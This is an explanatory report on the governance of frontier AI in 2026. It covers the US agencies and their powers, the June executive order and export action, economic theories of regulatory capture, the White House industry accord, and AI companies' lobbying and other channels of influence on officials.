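# Regulatory capture and politicisation in government oversight of frontier AI

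## Who oversees frontier AI and what powers they have

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Government oversight of frontier AI means finding out what these models can do and making their developers disclose, delay, change or answer for what they release. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning think tank, calls the term "frontier AI" a moving benchmark because a model must match or beat today's best to qualify, so last year's leader may no longer qualify. Conner puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead among American developers. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

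Much of the law on frontier AI is less than three years old. The pace quickened in the United States in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### One release, three institutions

Suppose a company called Halden has trained a model that is better at breaking into computer networks than any earlier model, and plans to release it in March.

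A legislature wrote the law that Halden works under, probably years earlier. Legislators act in advance and in general terms, deciding which companies a law covers, what those companies must do, who enforces it and how large the penalties can be. Suppose they required every frontier developer to publish a safety plan and to report any "critical safety incident", but did not define "critical". Such gaps can last for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

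An agency has to fill the gap. Agencies employ specialists, run tests, write detailed requirements and issue orders, within the powers a statute gives them. Here the agency's staff test Halden's model for two weeks and find that it sometimes breaks into a simulated hospital network. The staff could lawfully accept Halden's safeguards, ask for stronger ones or seek a delay, and this freedom to choose between lawful decisions is called discretion.

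The staff also know less than the company does when they choose. Halden's engineers have watched the model through months of training, and they know which tests it failed and which tests nobody ran. This information asymmetry, in which a company knows things about its models that the overseer cannot easily find out, makes the agency depend on what the company volunteers. That is a problem for an agency with real powers, because a company that expects to be punished for what it discloses has a reason to disclose less.

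Courts get involved last, and only if someone sues. If Halden challenged an order to delay the release, the judge would mainly consider whether the statute gave the agency that power and whether officials followed the proper procedure, and much less whether the model is dangerous. If criminals used the model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital might sue Halden for damages. The court would then have to decide whether Halden had met its duty of care, which is the obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

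### Five powers and the discretion each gives

Disclosure requirements usually leave officials the least discretion. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it is easy to check whether a company has done so. The law also requires them to report critical safety incidents, but someone must judge which incidents count.

Testing before release gives officials more to decide, including which models to test, for which dangers, for how long, and what result counts as failure. Even mandatory testing can give them little power over a release. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require testing by the federal government's own evaluators but would not let them block a release. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent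 that the evaluators had the staff and tools to keep up.

Licensing and export control let officials decide whether a product may reach its users at all. A licence is permission that a company must obtain beforehand. No American statute requires one for a frontier model, and an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that courts would immediately block any attempt to impose one without a statute. The Constitution may be a further obstacle. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) class limits on the open release of models as a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow.

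Of the US government's powers over frontier AI, export control combines the most discretion with the most immediate effect, which can be much the same as that of refusing a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls sales of sensitive technology to foreigners, can forbid a company to give foreign nationals access to a product. In June 2026 it used that power against Anthropic's Fable 5 model and a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), export controls normally aim at a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, but BIS named no prohibited use in this case. BIS has never made public the criteria it applied.

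The federal government is a large enough buyer that its purchasing conditions can shape AI products, although companies can decline to sell to it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the frontier models that federal agencies buy to reflect "objective truth" and not "top-down ideological bias", as quoted in the law firm Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Conditions like these can be so vague that two procurement officers applying them in good faith could reject different models.

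Under liability law, judges and juries, rather than agencies, decide after a harm whether a company was careful enough, and they have few standards to judge by. The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and that without agreed standards courts are less certain who is liable. It proposes a published scale of hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

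### Who holds the powers in December 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI models, so US federal oversight relies on presidential orders, older laws such as export controls, and agreements with AI companies.

The main federal testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the AI Safety Institute and was later called CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and has no authority to restrict a model. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre is also meant to be the industry's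 main point of contact in government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so the same staff examine the companies' products and defend the companies' interests overseas.

A newer body, the Super Intelligence Force, is closer to the president. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Force was set up within days to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). By mid-October it had started work with a 120-day deadline and told the laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton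 may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

States have gone further than Congress in writing binding law. California and New York have both legislated on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. The firm also describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily suspend, or "pre-empt", certain state AI laws.

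The European Union's AI Act sets specific duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, seek fines. The criteria that bring a model under the stricter duties are public. The best known is a presumption that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the Commission may also designate models below that threshold. Britain has no dedicated AI statute. Its AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests models by agreement with their makers.

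| Place | Body | What it can do | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models fall under the voluntary review | No |
| US, federal | CAISSI | Tests models under voluntary agreements | No |
| US, federal | BIS | Restricts foreign nationals' access through export controls | In effect, yes |
| US, federal | Super Intelligence Force | Carries out a voluntary accord with six companies | No formal power |
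| US, states | California; New York has passed a similar law | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports; the attorney general can sue for penalties | No |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Demands documents and evaluates models; the Commission can impose fines and order restrictions | Yes, under the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement | No |

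### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The NSA is in the table because of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3, the part that matters for oversight, gave officials 60 days to build two things.

One was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models cross it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that posed only biological dangers would fall outside it.

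The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", who receive it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The company can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the partners receive the model, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency, designed the framework, and NIST was only consulted.

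Two clauses limit the order's legal force. Nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a company that thinks the NSA misjudged its model would need another law to sue under.

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called the ceremony off hours beforehand. "I think it gets in the way," he told reporters, with America's lead over China in mind. The leaked draft, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, made the review voluntary, as the signed order does, and had the same clause ruling out licensing. The Washington Times (2026) also described it as an invitation to the companies. Several accounts have since exaggerated how far the draft went. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*,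 for instance, describes a mandatory 90-day review that the White House cut to a voluntary 30-day one. The confusion may go back to the weeks before, when, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, the administration floated a required review and then distanced itself from the idea. The only important difference between the two texts is the cut from 90 days to 30. The other changes are small. For example, the signed version has officials consult the Secretary of Commerce through NIST's director, while the draft named only the director.

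Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order. The White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. In an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but thought it dangerous to leave so much to the NSA director, since the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and judges who meets it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

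Observers disagree about how voluntary the review is in practice. Ten days after the signing, BIS moved against Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received clearance for a broad launch only in July. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, concludes that the administration now runs a de facto licensing system, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. An unnamed senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate, and Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate. The White House is right that the review is legally voluntary, but the events of June and July give developers good reason to doubt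 that they can safely decline it.

The framework itself might settle some of this, but officials finished it in August without publishing it, and it was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders could not tell at that point, including which models the framework covers. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmarks with the EU's public criteria. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large developers have read the framework and open-source developers mostly have not.

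Secret criteria and wide discretion raise two concerns. One is regulatory capture, in which the companies under oversight use their influence to obtain decisions that serve them against the public interest. The other is politicisation, in which officeholders use oversight powers, staff or findings for their own or their party's advantage instead of the purpose set by law.

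## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The outcome may be a law, a habit of enforcing the law against some firms and not others, an agency without the money to do its work, or the absence of any rule. Lobbying that benefits the public is not capture under this definition, and neither is a policy that fails for reasons other than industry influence. This is stricter than the way people often use "capture", which is for any rule that a company likes.

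### Five firms against 200 million people

The modern theory of capture started with the Chicago economist George Stigler's article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler saw regulation as something valuable that industries try to obtain from the state in exchange for votes and money, while many economists at the time saw it as a remedy for failing markets. An industry might want a subsidy, help in fixing prices, or protection from new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new major carrier start up since 1938.

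An industry can win even when the public loses more than the industry gains. Suppose a rule would bring five firms $100 million each in extra profit and would cost 200 million people $5 each. The public would lose $1 billion, twice the firms' gain. But saving $5 is not worth the hour it would take a person to learn that the rule exists, while each firm has good reason to spend millions on it. Five firms can also easily agree on how to split the spending. If they spend $20 million, their opponents could match it with ten cents each, but collecting ten cents from 200 million people would cost far more than it raised. People who gave nothing would also benefit if the rule failed, so most would leave the giving to others.

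Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, because trucks were taking their freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. He found higher limits in states where farms had more trucks, and also where railways mostly carried goods over distances too long for trucks to compete.

Regulators often give consumers something too, instead of setting prices as high as a monopolist would. Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why. In his model, a politician's support falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit. The politician raises the price until the support lost among consumers equals the support gained from the industry. Close to the monopoly price, a small cut costs the firms almost nothing and still pleases voters, so the politician always sets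 the price below that level. The five firms above might have to settle for $300 million. An industry can therefore complain sincerely about a rule that it has largely captured.

Industries sometimes lose fights over regulation. In 1978 Congress abolished the controls that had protected the airlines, although most of the big carriers objected. Stigler's argument gives a reason to suspect capture when benefits are concentrated and costs are spread across many people, but it does not prove that capture has happened in a given case.

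### What it costs to keep an agency honest

Stigler and Peltzman paid little attention to what goes on inside government. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole distinguished the legislature from the agency that works for it, and asked what happens when the agency learns something the regulated firm would pay to keep quiet. A simplified case with invented numbers illustrates their reasoning.

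A legislature wants a company to protect hospital networks for a year. The work will cost either $80 million or $100 million, with equal odds, and only the company knows which. The hospitals cannot go without protection, and a high-cost company would refuse anything less than $100 million, so the legislature has to offer that much. A low-cost company then receives $20 million more than it needed. Economists call this an information rent, profit that comes from knowing something the buyer does not.

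To get some of that money back, the legislature sends an agency to examine the company's costs. When costs are low, the agency finds proof of this half the time, and the legislature can then pay only $80 million. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency can hide proof but cannot forge it.

The agency's silence is now worth up to $20 million to a low-cost company. The company cannot simply hand over cash, and substitutes such as a comfortable job later are worth less to the official than they cost the company. Suppose the official values each dollar the company spends at 50 cents. The company's best offer is then worth $10 million to the official, and the legislature can outbid it by promising the agency just over $10 million for proof of low costs. The company then pays no bribe, but the public pays about $10 million each time the agency proves that costs are low, only because a bribe was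 possible.

The legislature could instead make silence less valuable by repaying most of what the company spends, rather than paying a flat price. A low-cost company would then keep only $4 million when the agency finds nothing, so a reward of $2 million would be enough. The drawback is waste, because a company that gets most of its money back has little reason to economise. A high-cost company would now spend $110 million.

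| Company's costs | Chance | Public pays under a flat price | Public pays when it repays costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1/2 | $100m | $110m |
| Low, and the agency finds proof | 1/4 | $80m + $10m reward | $80m + $2m reward |
| Low, and the agency finds nothing | 1/4 | $100m | $84m |
| Average | | $97.5m | $96.5m |

If officials always reported honestly without a reward, the flat price would average $95 million and repayment $96 million, so the legislature would choose the flat price. The risk of capture leads it to choose repayment instead, because the agency's finding then changes the price by only $4 million rather than $20 million, and the company has less to gain from influencing officials. Limiting officials' discretion in this way wastes money when costs are high, but here it is cheaper than paying them to report honestly.

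When a frontier AI company benefits from a regulator's silence, the benefit is more likely to be an earlier launch than the ability to charge higher prices. A tester who finds a dangerous capability and doesn't report it spares the company a delay that might cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments do not pay civil servants rewards on that scale. They could instead make every large model wait 30 days before launch, whatever the tests find. This would make a tester's silence worth less to the company, but it would also delay harmless models.

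### Capture without payment, and how to prove it

Officials can also come to favour an industry without expecting anything from it. James Kwak, a law professor, called this "cultural capture" in an essay on the 2008 financial crisis in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. He argued that regulators lean towards the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. Before the crisis, the people financial regulators most respected believed that banks could manage their own risks, so regulators could come to share that belief without being bribed.

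Cultural capture is plausible but very hard to demonstrate. An official persuaded by a good argument will write the same memo as one who admires the person making it. One partial check is whether officials accepted an argument from a company after rejecting the same argument from an outsider.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture, and the right remedy depends on which it is. Suppose an honest system of testing would be worth $10 billion to the public after its costs. If industry pressure reduces that to $4 billion, the capture is weak, and abolishing the system would lose the public that $4 billion. Capture is strong when it does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. People who discover industry influence often propose abolition right away, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

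Carpenter's own chapter in the book sets a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry meant to cause the shift and took steps that could plausibly have done so. A suspicious pattern is not enough, because an honest regulator could produce the same one. For example, large, established drug companies tend to get approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration faster than newcomers do. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) showed that this could happen without favouritism, because officials have seen more of the older companies' work and need less time to judge it.

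### What people mistake for capture

Lobbying is the activity most often mistaken for regulatory capture. If a company's engineers correctly tell an agency that one of its tests is broken, both the company and the public benefit when the agency fixes it. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as unavoidable and even desirable, especially in AI, where companies hold much of the expertise.

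Officials can also make bad decisions without industry pressure. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 may have been a mistake, but it would count as capture only if a company, such as a competitor, had pushed for it.

Sometimes politicians put pressure on companies. Fred McChesney described this as rent extraction in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987). For example, a senator might introduce a bill that would cost the five firms $500 million, then let it die after they donate $50 million to the senator's allies. An outsider would see donations followed by the death of a bill, as in a case of capture. But the firms would be $50 million worse off than if the senator had never written the bill. To distinguish rent extraction from capture, an investigator needs to know who acted first and whether the industry ended up better off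 than before the threat.

A rule can also have both sincere and self-interested supporters. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after two groups that benefited from or supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers made money from them because drinkers had nowhere else to buy.

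A rule can be good even if the bootleggers support it, but their support is a reason to look closely at the details. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that the details were the problem with a 1977 American clean-air law. They described how environmental groups and the producers of high-sulphur eastern coal came to support the same requirement, that new power plants install expensive equipment to clean their smoke. Many plants could have cut pollution more cheaply by burning cleaner coal from the West, but the eastern mines would have lost customers. Some critics say large AI companies are the bootleggers of safety regulation. Whether they are right depends on how the rules affect smaller rivals.

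### Whose public interest?

The definition is weak because nobody has settled what the public interest is. Someone who mainly fears that China will win the AI race and someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic can disagree completely about whether the same lenient rule serves the public. Each can find a lobbyist who wanted the outcome they dislike. Calling that outcome "captured" then adds little except an accusation of bad faith.

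Wei and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the public interest as "often ill-defined", and because people disagree about the goals of regulation, they decline to say which AI policies count as captured. They also question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture when it suits them.

Defining capture by the amount of influence alone, without reference to the public interest, would make a good safety law count as captured if companies had helped to write it. Another option is to measure an agency against the purpose its statute sets. This works well for agencies but helps much less when the industry shaped the statute itself or when there is no statute.

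A narrower approach is to look for outcomes that every side would consider failures. Hardly anyone who cares about either speed or safety would defend an agency that helps a company hide a failed test, or a rule that raises costs and makes nobody safer. The objection defeats the many accusations of capture that depend on ranking speed above caution or the reverse, but not those based on shared goals, including goals that the companies have publicly accepted.

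### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The voluntary accord that Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia is a good test because much about its origin is public. It has been called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Mascellino describes its four layers. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor checks them again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also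 agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open turning the steps into law later.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted Trump's AI industry pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reports that the idea came from his conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, around the time of a state dinner for China's president. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Politico's sources also credited Huang and administration officials with helping to shape the text. Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed the pledge.

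Nothing in the accord is legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise might count as deception, but Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

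The original text had no deadlines either. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes softer wording for the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to convene by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

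Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman whose district is in Silicon Valley, opposes the accord, arguing that "tech billionaires" should not write their own rules, just as airlines are not allowed to certify their own planes. Its supporters answer that the companies understand the models best and can act at once, while Congress is stuck. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg himself described it as a start.

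Industry influence is unusually well documented here, since the head of one of the companies wrote the draft. It is less clear whether that influence caused the outcome. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Officials who already wanted self-regulation may have accepted Zuckerberg's draft because it matched their plans. They may also have acquired that preference from the industry, as Kwak's theory would suggest, but that would need separate evidence.

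Rent extraction may also have played some part. Trump said the executives agreed at the same meeting to do more for communities near data centres, by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. Such an agreement was useful to an administration facing opposition to data centres a few weeks before the midterm elections.

It is harder to establish whether the accord harms the public. The signatories have accepted its goals of making controls work and getting problems fixed, so harm can be measured against those goals. Whether the public is worse off by that measure depends on what would have happened without the accord. If the alternative was nothing, the accord is a small gain. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) gives some support to this view, since it reports that Trump promised the same day not to limit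 AI development. It also reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, so the gain may be very small.

If the accord took the place of a binding law, the public may have lost a lot. The Speaker's role in the accord's origin therefore deserves attention, because he has great influence over which bills reach a vote in the House. After the White House meeting, Speaker Johnson said that advances in technology had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". He could have been describing Congress fairly or making an excuse for inaction.

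If the accord is capture, it is the kind in which an industry gets weaker rules than the public needs. It does not look like the kind Stigler had in mind, because Microsoft and Amazon stayed out without penalty and the text places no burden on newcomers.

The case for capture would be strong if records showed that officials had been preparing binding requirements and dropped them in exchange for the accord, or if earlier drafts showed that the companies had removed penalties or government access to the audits. It would also be stronger if the signatories now lobbied against the law that they acknowledged in the accord may one day make sense. The case would weaken if documents from before the state dinner showed that the administration had rejected binding rules for its own reasons, or if the companies supported a law with penalties. It would also weaken if an auditor's finding made a company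 delay a release that it would not otherwise have delayed.

Based on what was public in early December, the industry clearly influenced the accord, but harm has not been proven, so it is too early to call the accord capture. Khanna's objection does not depend on whether it is capture. When companies write their own commitments and hire their own auditors, outsiders have little reason to trust the result until they can see what the auditors found.

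## How AI companies influence the officials who oversee them

Reporters could trace the White House accord to a draft by Mark Zuckerberg. Most industry influence leaves no such record, so in January and February 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from congressional staffs, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most of the experts were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence officials and asked which mattered most in AI.

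Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine. They brought up the social or intellectual status of AI executives in seven interviews, and described donations and gifts as an important channel at the time in only four.

The counts measure what informed observers worry about, which may differ from what changes policy. A broad category such as agenda-setting will get more mentions than a narrow one, and a printed list may remind people of channels they would not have raised themselves. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had.

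### Setting the agenda and controlling information

Agenda-setting means getting officials to consider some problems and remedies and to ignore others. If a company does this well, officials never draft the bills it fears, so it doesn't have to fight them. The experts heard companies tell policymakers that regulation would make America lose an "arms race" with China. They also heard companies argue for regulating particular uses of AI, which moves legal duties from the maker of a model to its customers.

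A company can also set the agenda by acting first. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which says what safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and other developers followed with similar documents. Some of the experts feared that such policies would become the template for regulation. To some extent they did, since California's law requires large developers to publish a similar safety framework. But legislators may have copied the idea because it was workable, and Wei and colleagues say that self-regulation is often beneficial.

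Information management is the selective release of facts. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed much less about the model than it had about earlier ones, though developers still normally published such details then. Companies also bring officials examples of responsible use. An official who hears only those examples may reason carefully and still underestimate the risks.

Companies can influence an agency by giving it too much information as well as too little. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that companies can gain control of a regulatory decision by sending an agency more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. She called this "information capture". American agencies are exposed to it because they usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider those comments before issuing the final version.

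In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such influence in comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies. They gathered 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing mass-campaign duplicates and comments under two pages. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a test against hand-labelled comments, the model found between 81% and 90% of the cited sources, depending on the form of the citation.

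Businesses provided less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited far more law and government material than their members did, so the companies may be leaving the legal argument to them.

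The researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so most often, as earlier research had found in the food industry. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

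These results are good evidence that AI companies are not overwhelming agencies with research, at least in public comments. They are weaker evidence about information capture in general, because the study counts only citations. It misses cases where a developer describes in its own words how a model behaved during training, which gives the agency information nobody else has. The study also could not measure influence, since many of the proposals had not led to a rule.

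An agency's reply to a comment does not show whether the comment had any influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments, especially those from well-funded groups, to protect a rule against later lawsuits.

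### Direct lobbying and its cost

Lobbyists meet officials, testify, supply wording for bills and host dinners. They get access easily, partly because elected officials worry that refusing a meeting will look like a snub. On 10 December 2025, for example, the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman joined technology executives at a televised meeting with President Trump and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), the visitors successfully pressed for measures including more AI chip exports.

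American companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. The Financial Times added up the filings for the first half of 2026, and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports the totals.

| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
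| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter, up 61% from a year earlier. POGO seems to use a broader count than the Financial Times, so its total should not be added to the figures in the table.

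Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had a total of 307 lobbyists in early 2026, or more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). At their pace in the first half of the year, the four companies in the table would spend about $35 million on lobbying in 2026. That is less than 1% of the $5.33 billion in federal lobbying reported for 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. AI developers, executives and investors gave far more, over $180 million, to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

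Companies list the topics they lobbied on in their filings but do not have to disclose what they wanted. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter. Nvidia has also lobbied on export controls. Anthropic has publicly called for tighter limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia for looser ones, so their combined spending is a poor measure of industry support for either position. Each company's spending total also covers all its lobbying, which for Meta includes privacy and children's online safety.

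### Jobs, friendships and status

The revolving door is the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate. The hope of a later job at a company can influence officials while they are still in government, and companies that hire former officials gain people who know how a rule came about and whom to call about it.

The best-known case of an official moving to an AI company is that of Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs and a critic of the big technology companies. After leaving office he became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, the French AI developer, and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from the Act's requirements. In Washington, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at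 Schumer's first forum on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US testing centre now called CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. None of these moves shows that anyone favoured a company while in office.

The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about how serious company influence on officials was in 2024, when there were few rules to interpret. Several expected it to grow once a single line of regulation could decide whether a company made money. One compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, when there were few people who understood the technology but didn't want to work in the industry.

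Companies sometimes fund government posts directly. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. One expert observed that technical staff make an office less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. Someone who wants strict laws may see that as industry influence, while someone who fears badly written laws will see it as competence.

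AI companies can influence officials through status, without offering them jobs. Some politicians like to be seen with a famous chief executive and may adopt the executive's opinions. The experts interviewed also described company leaders who dismissed outside critics as out of date and said that only "builders" understand AI well enough to judge its risks. None of the experts thought that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry in the way James Kwak believed financial regulators had with banks, but the interviews recorded impressions and could not test for such a bias.

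### Universities and standards committees

AI companies influence officials partly through people the officials regard as independent. Academics who study large models often need computing power that only companies can provide, so they have a reason to choose projects that companies like. A company can also give grants, advisory posts and publicity to researchers who already agree with it, so it does not need to pay professors to change their minds. Those researchers' work will then reach officials more often than their critics' work does.

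These ties extend to the industry's critics. At FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, one expert asked a small group of researchers, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind. The expert recalled that a large share had. A past affiliation does not make someone's research wrong, and these people remained critics. It is harder to trace whether company money changed what officials read and then what they decided.

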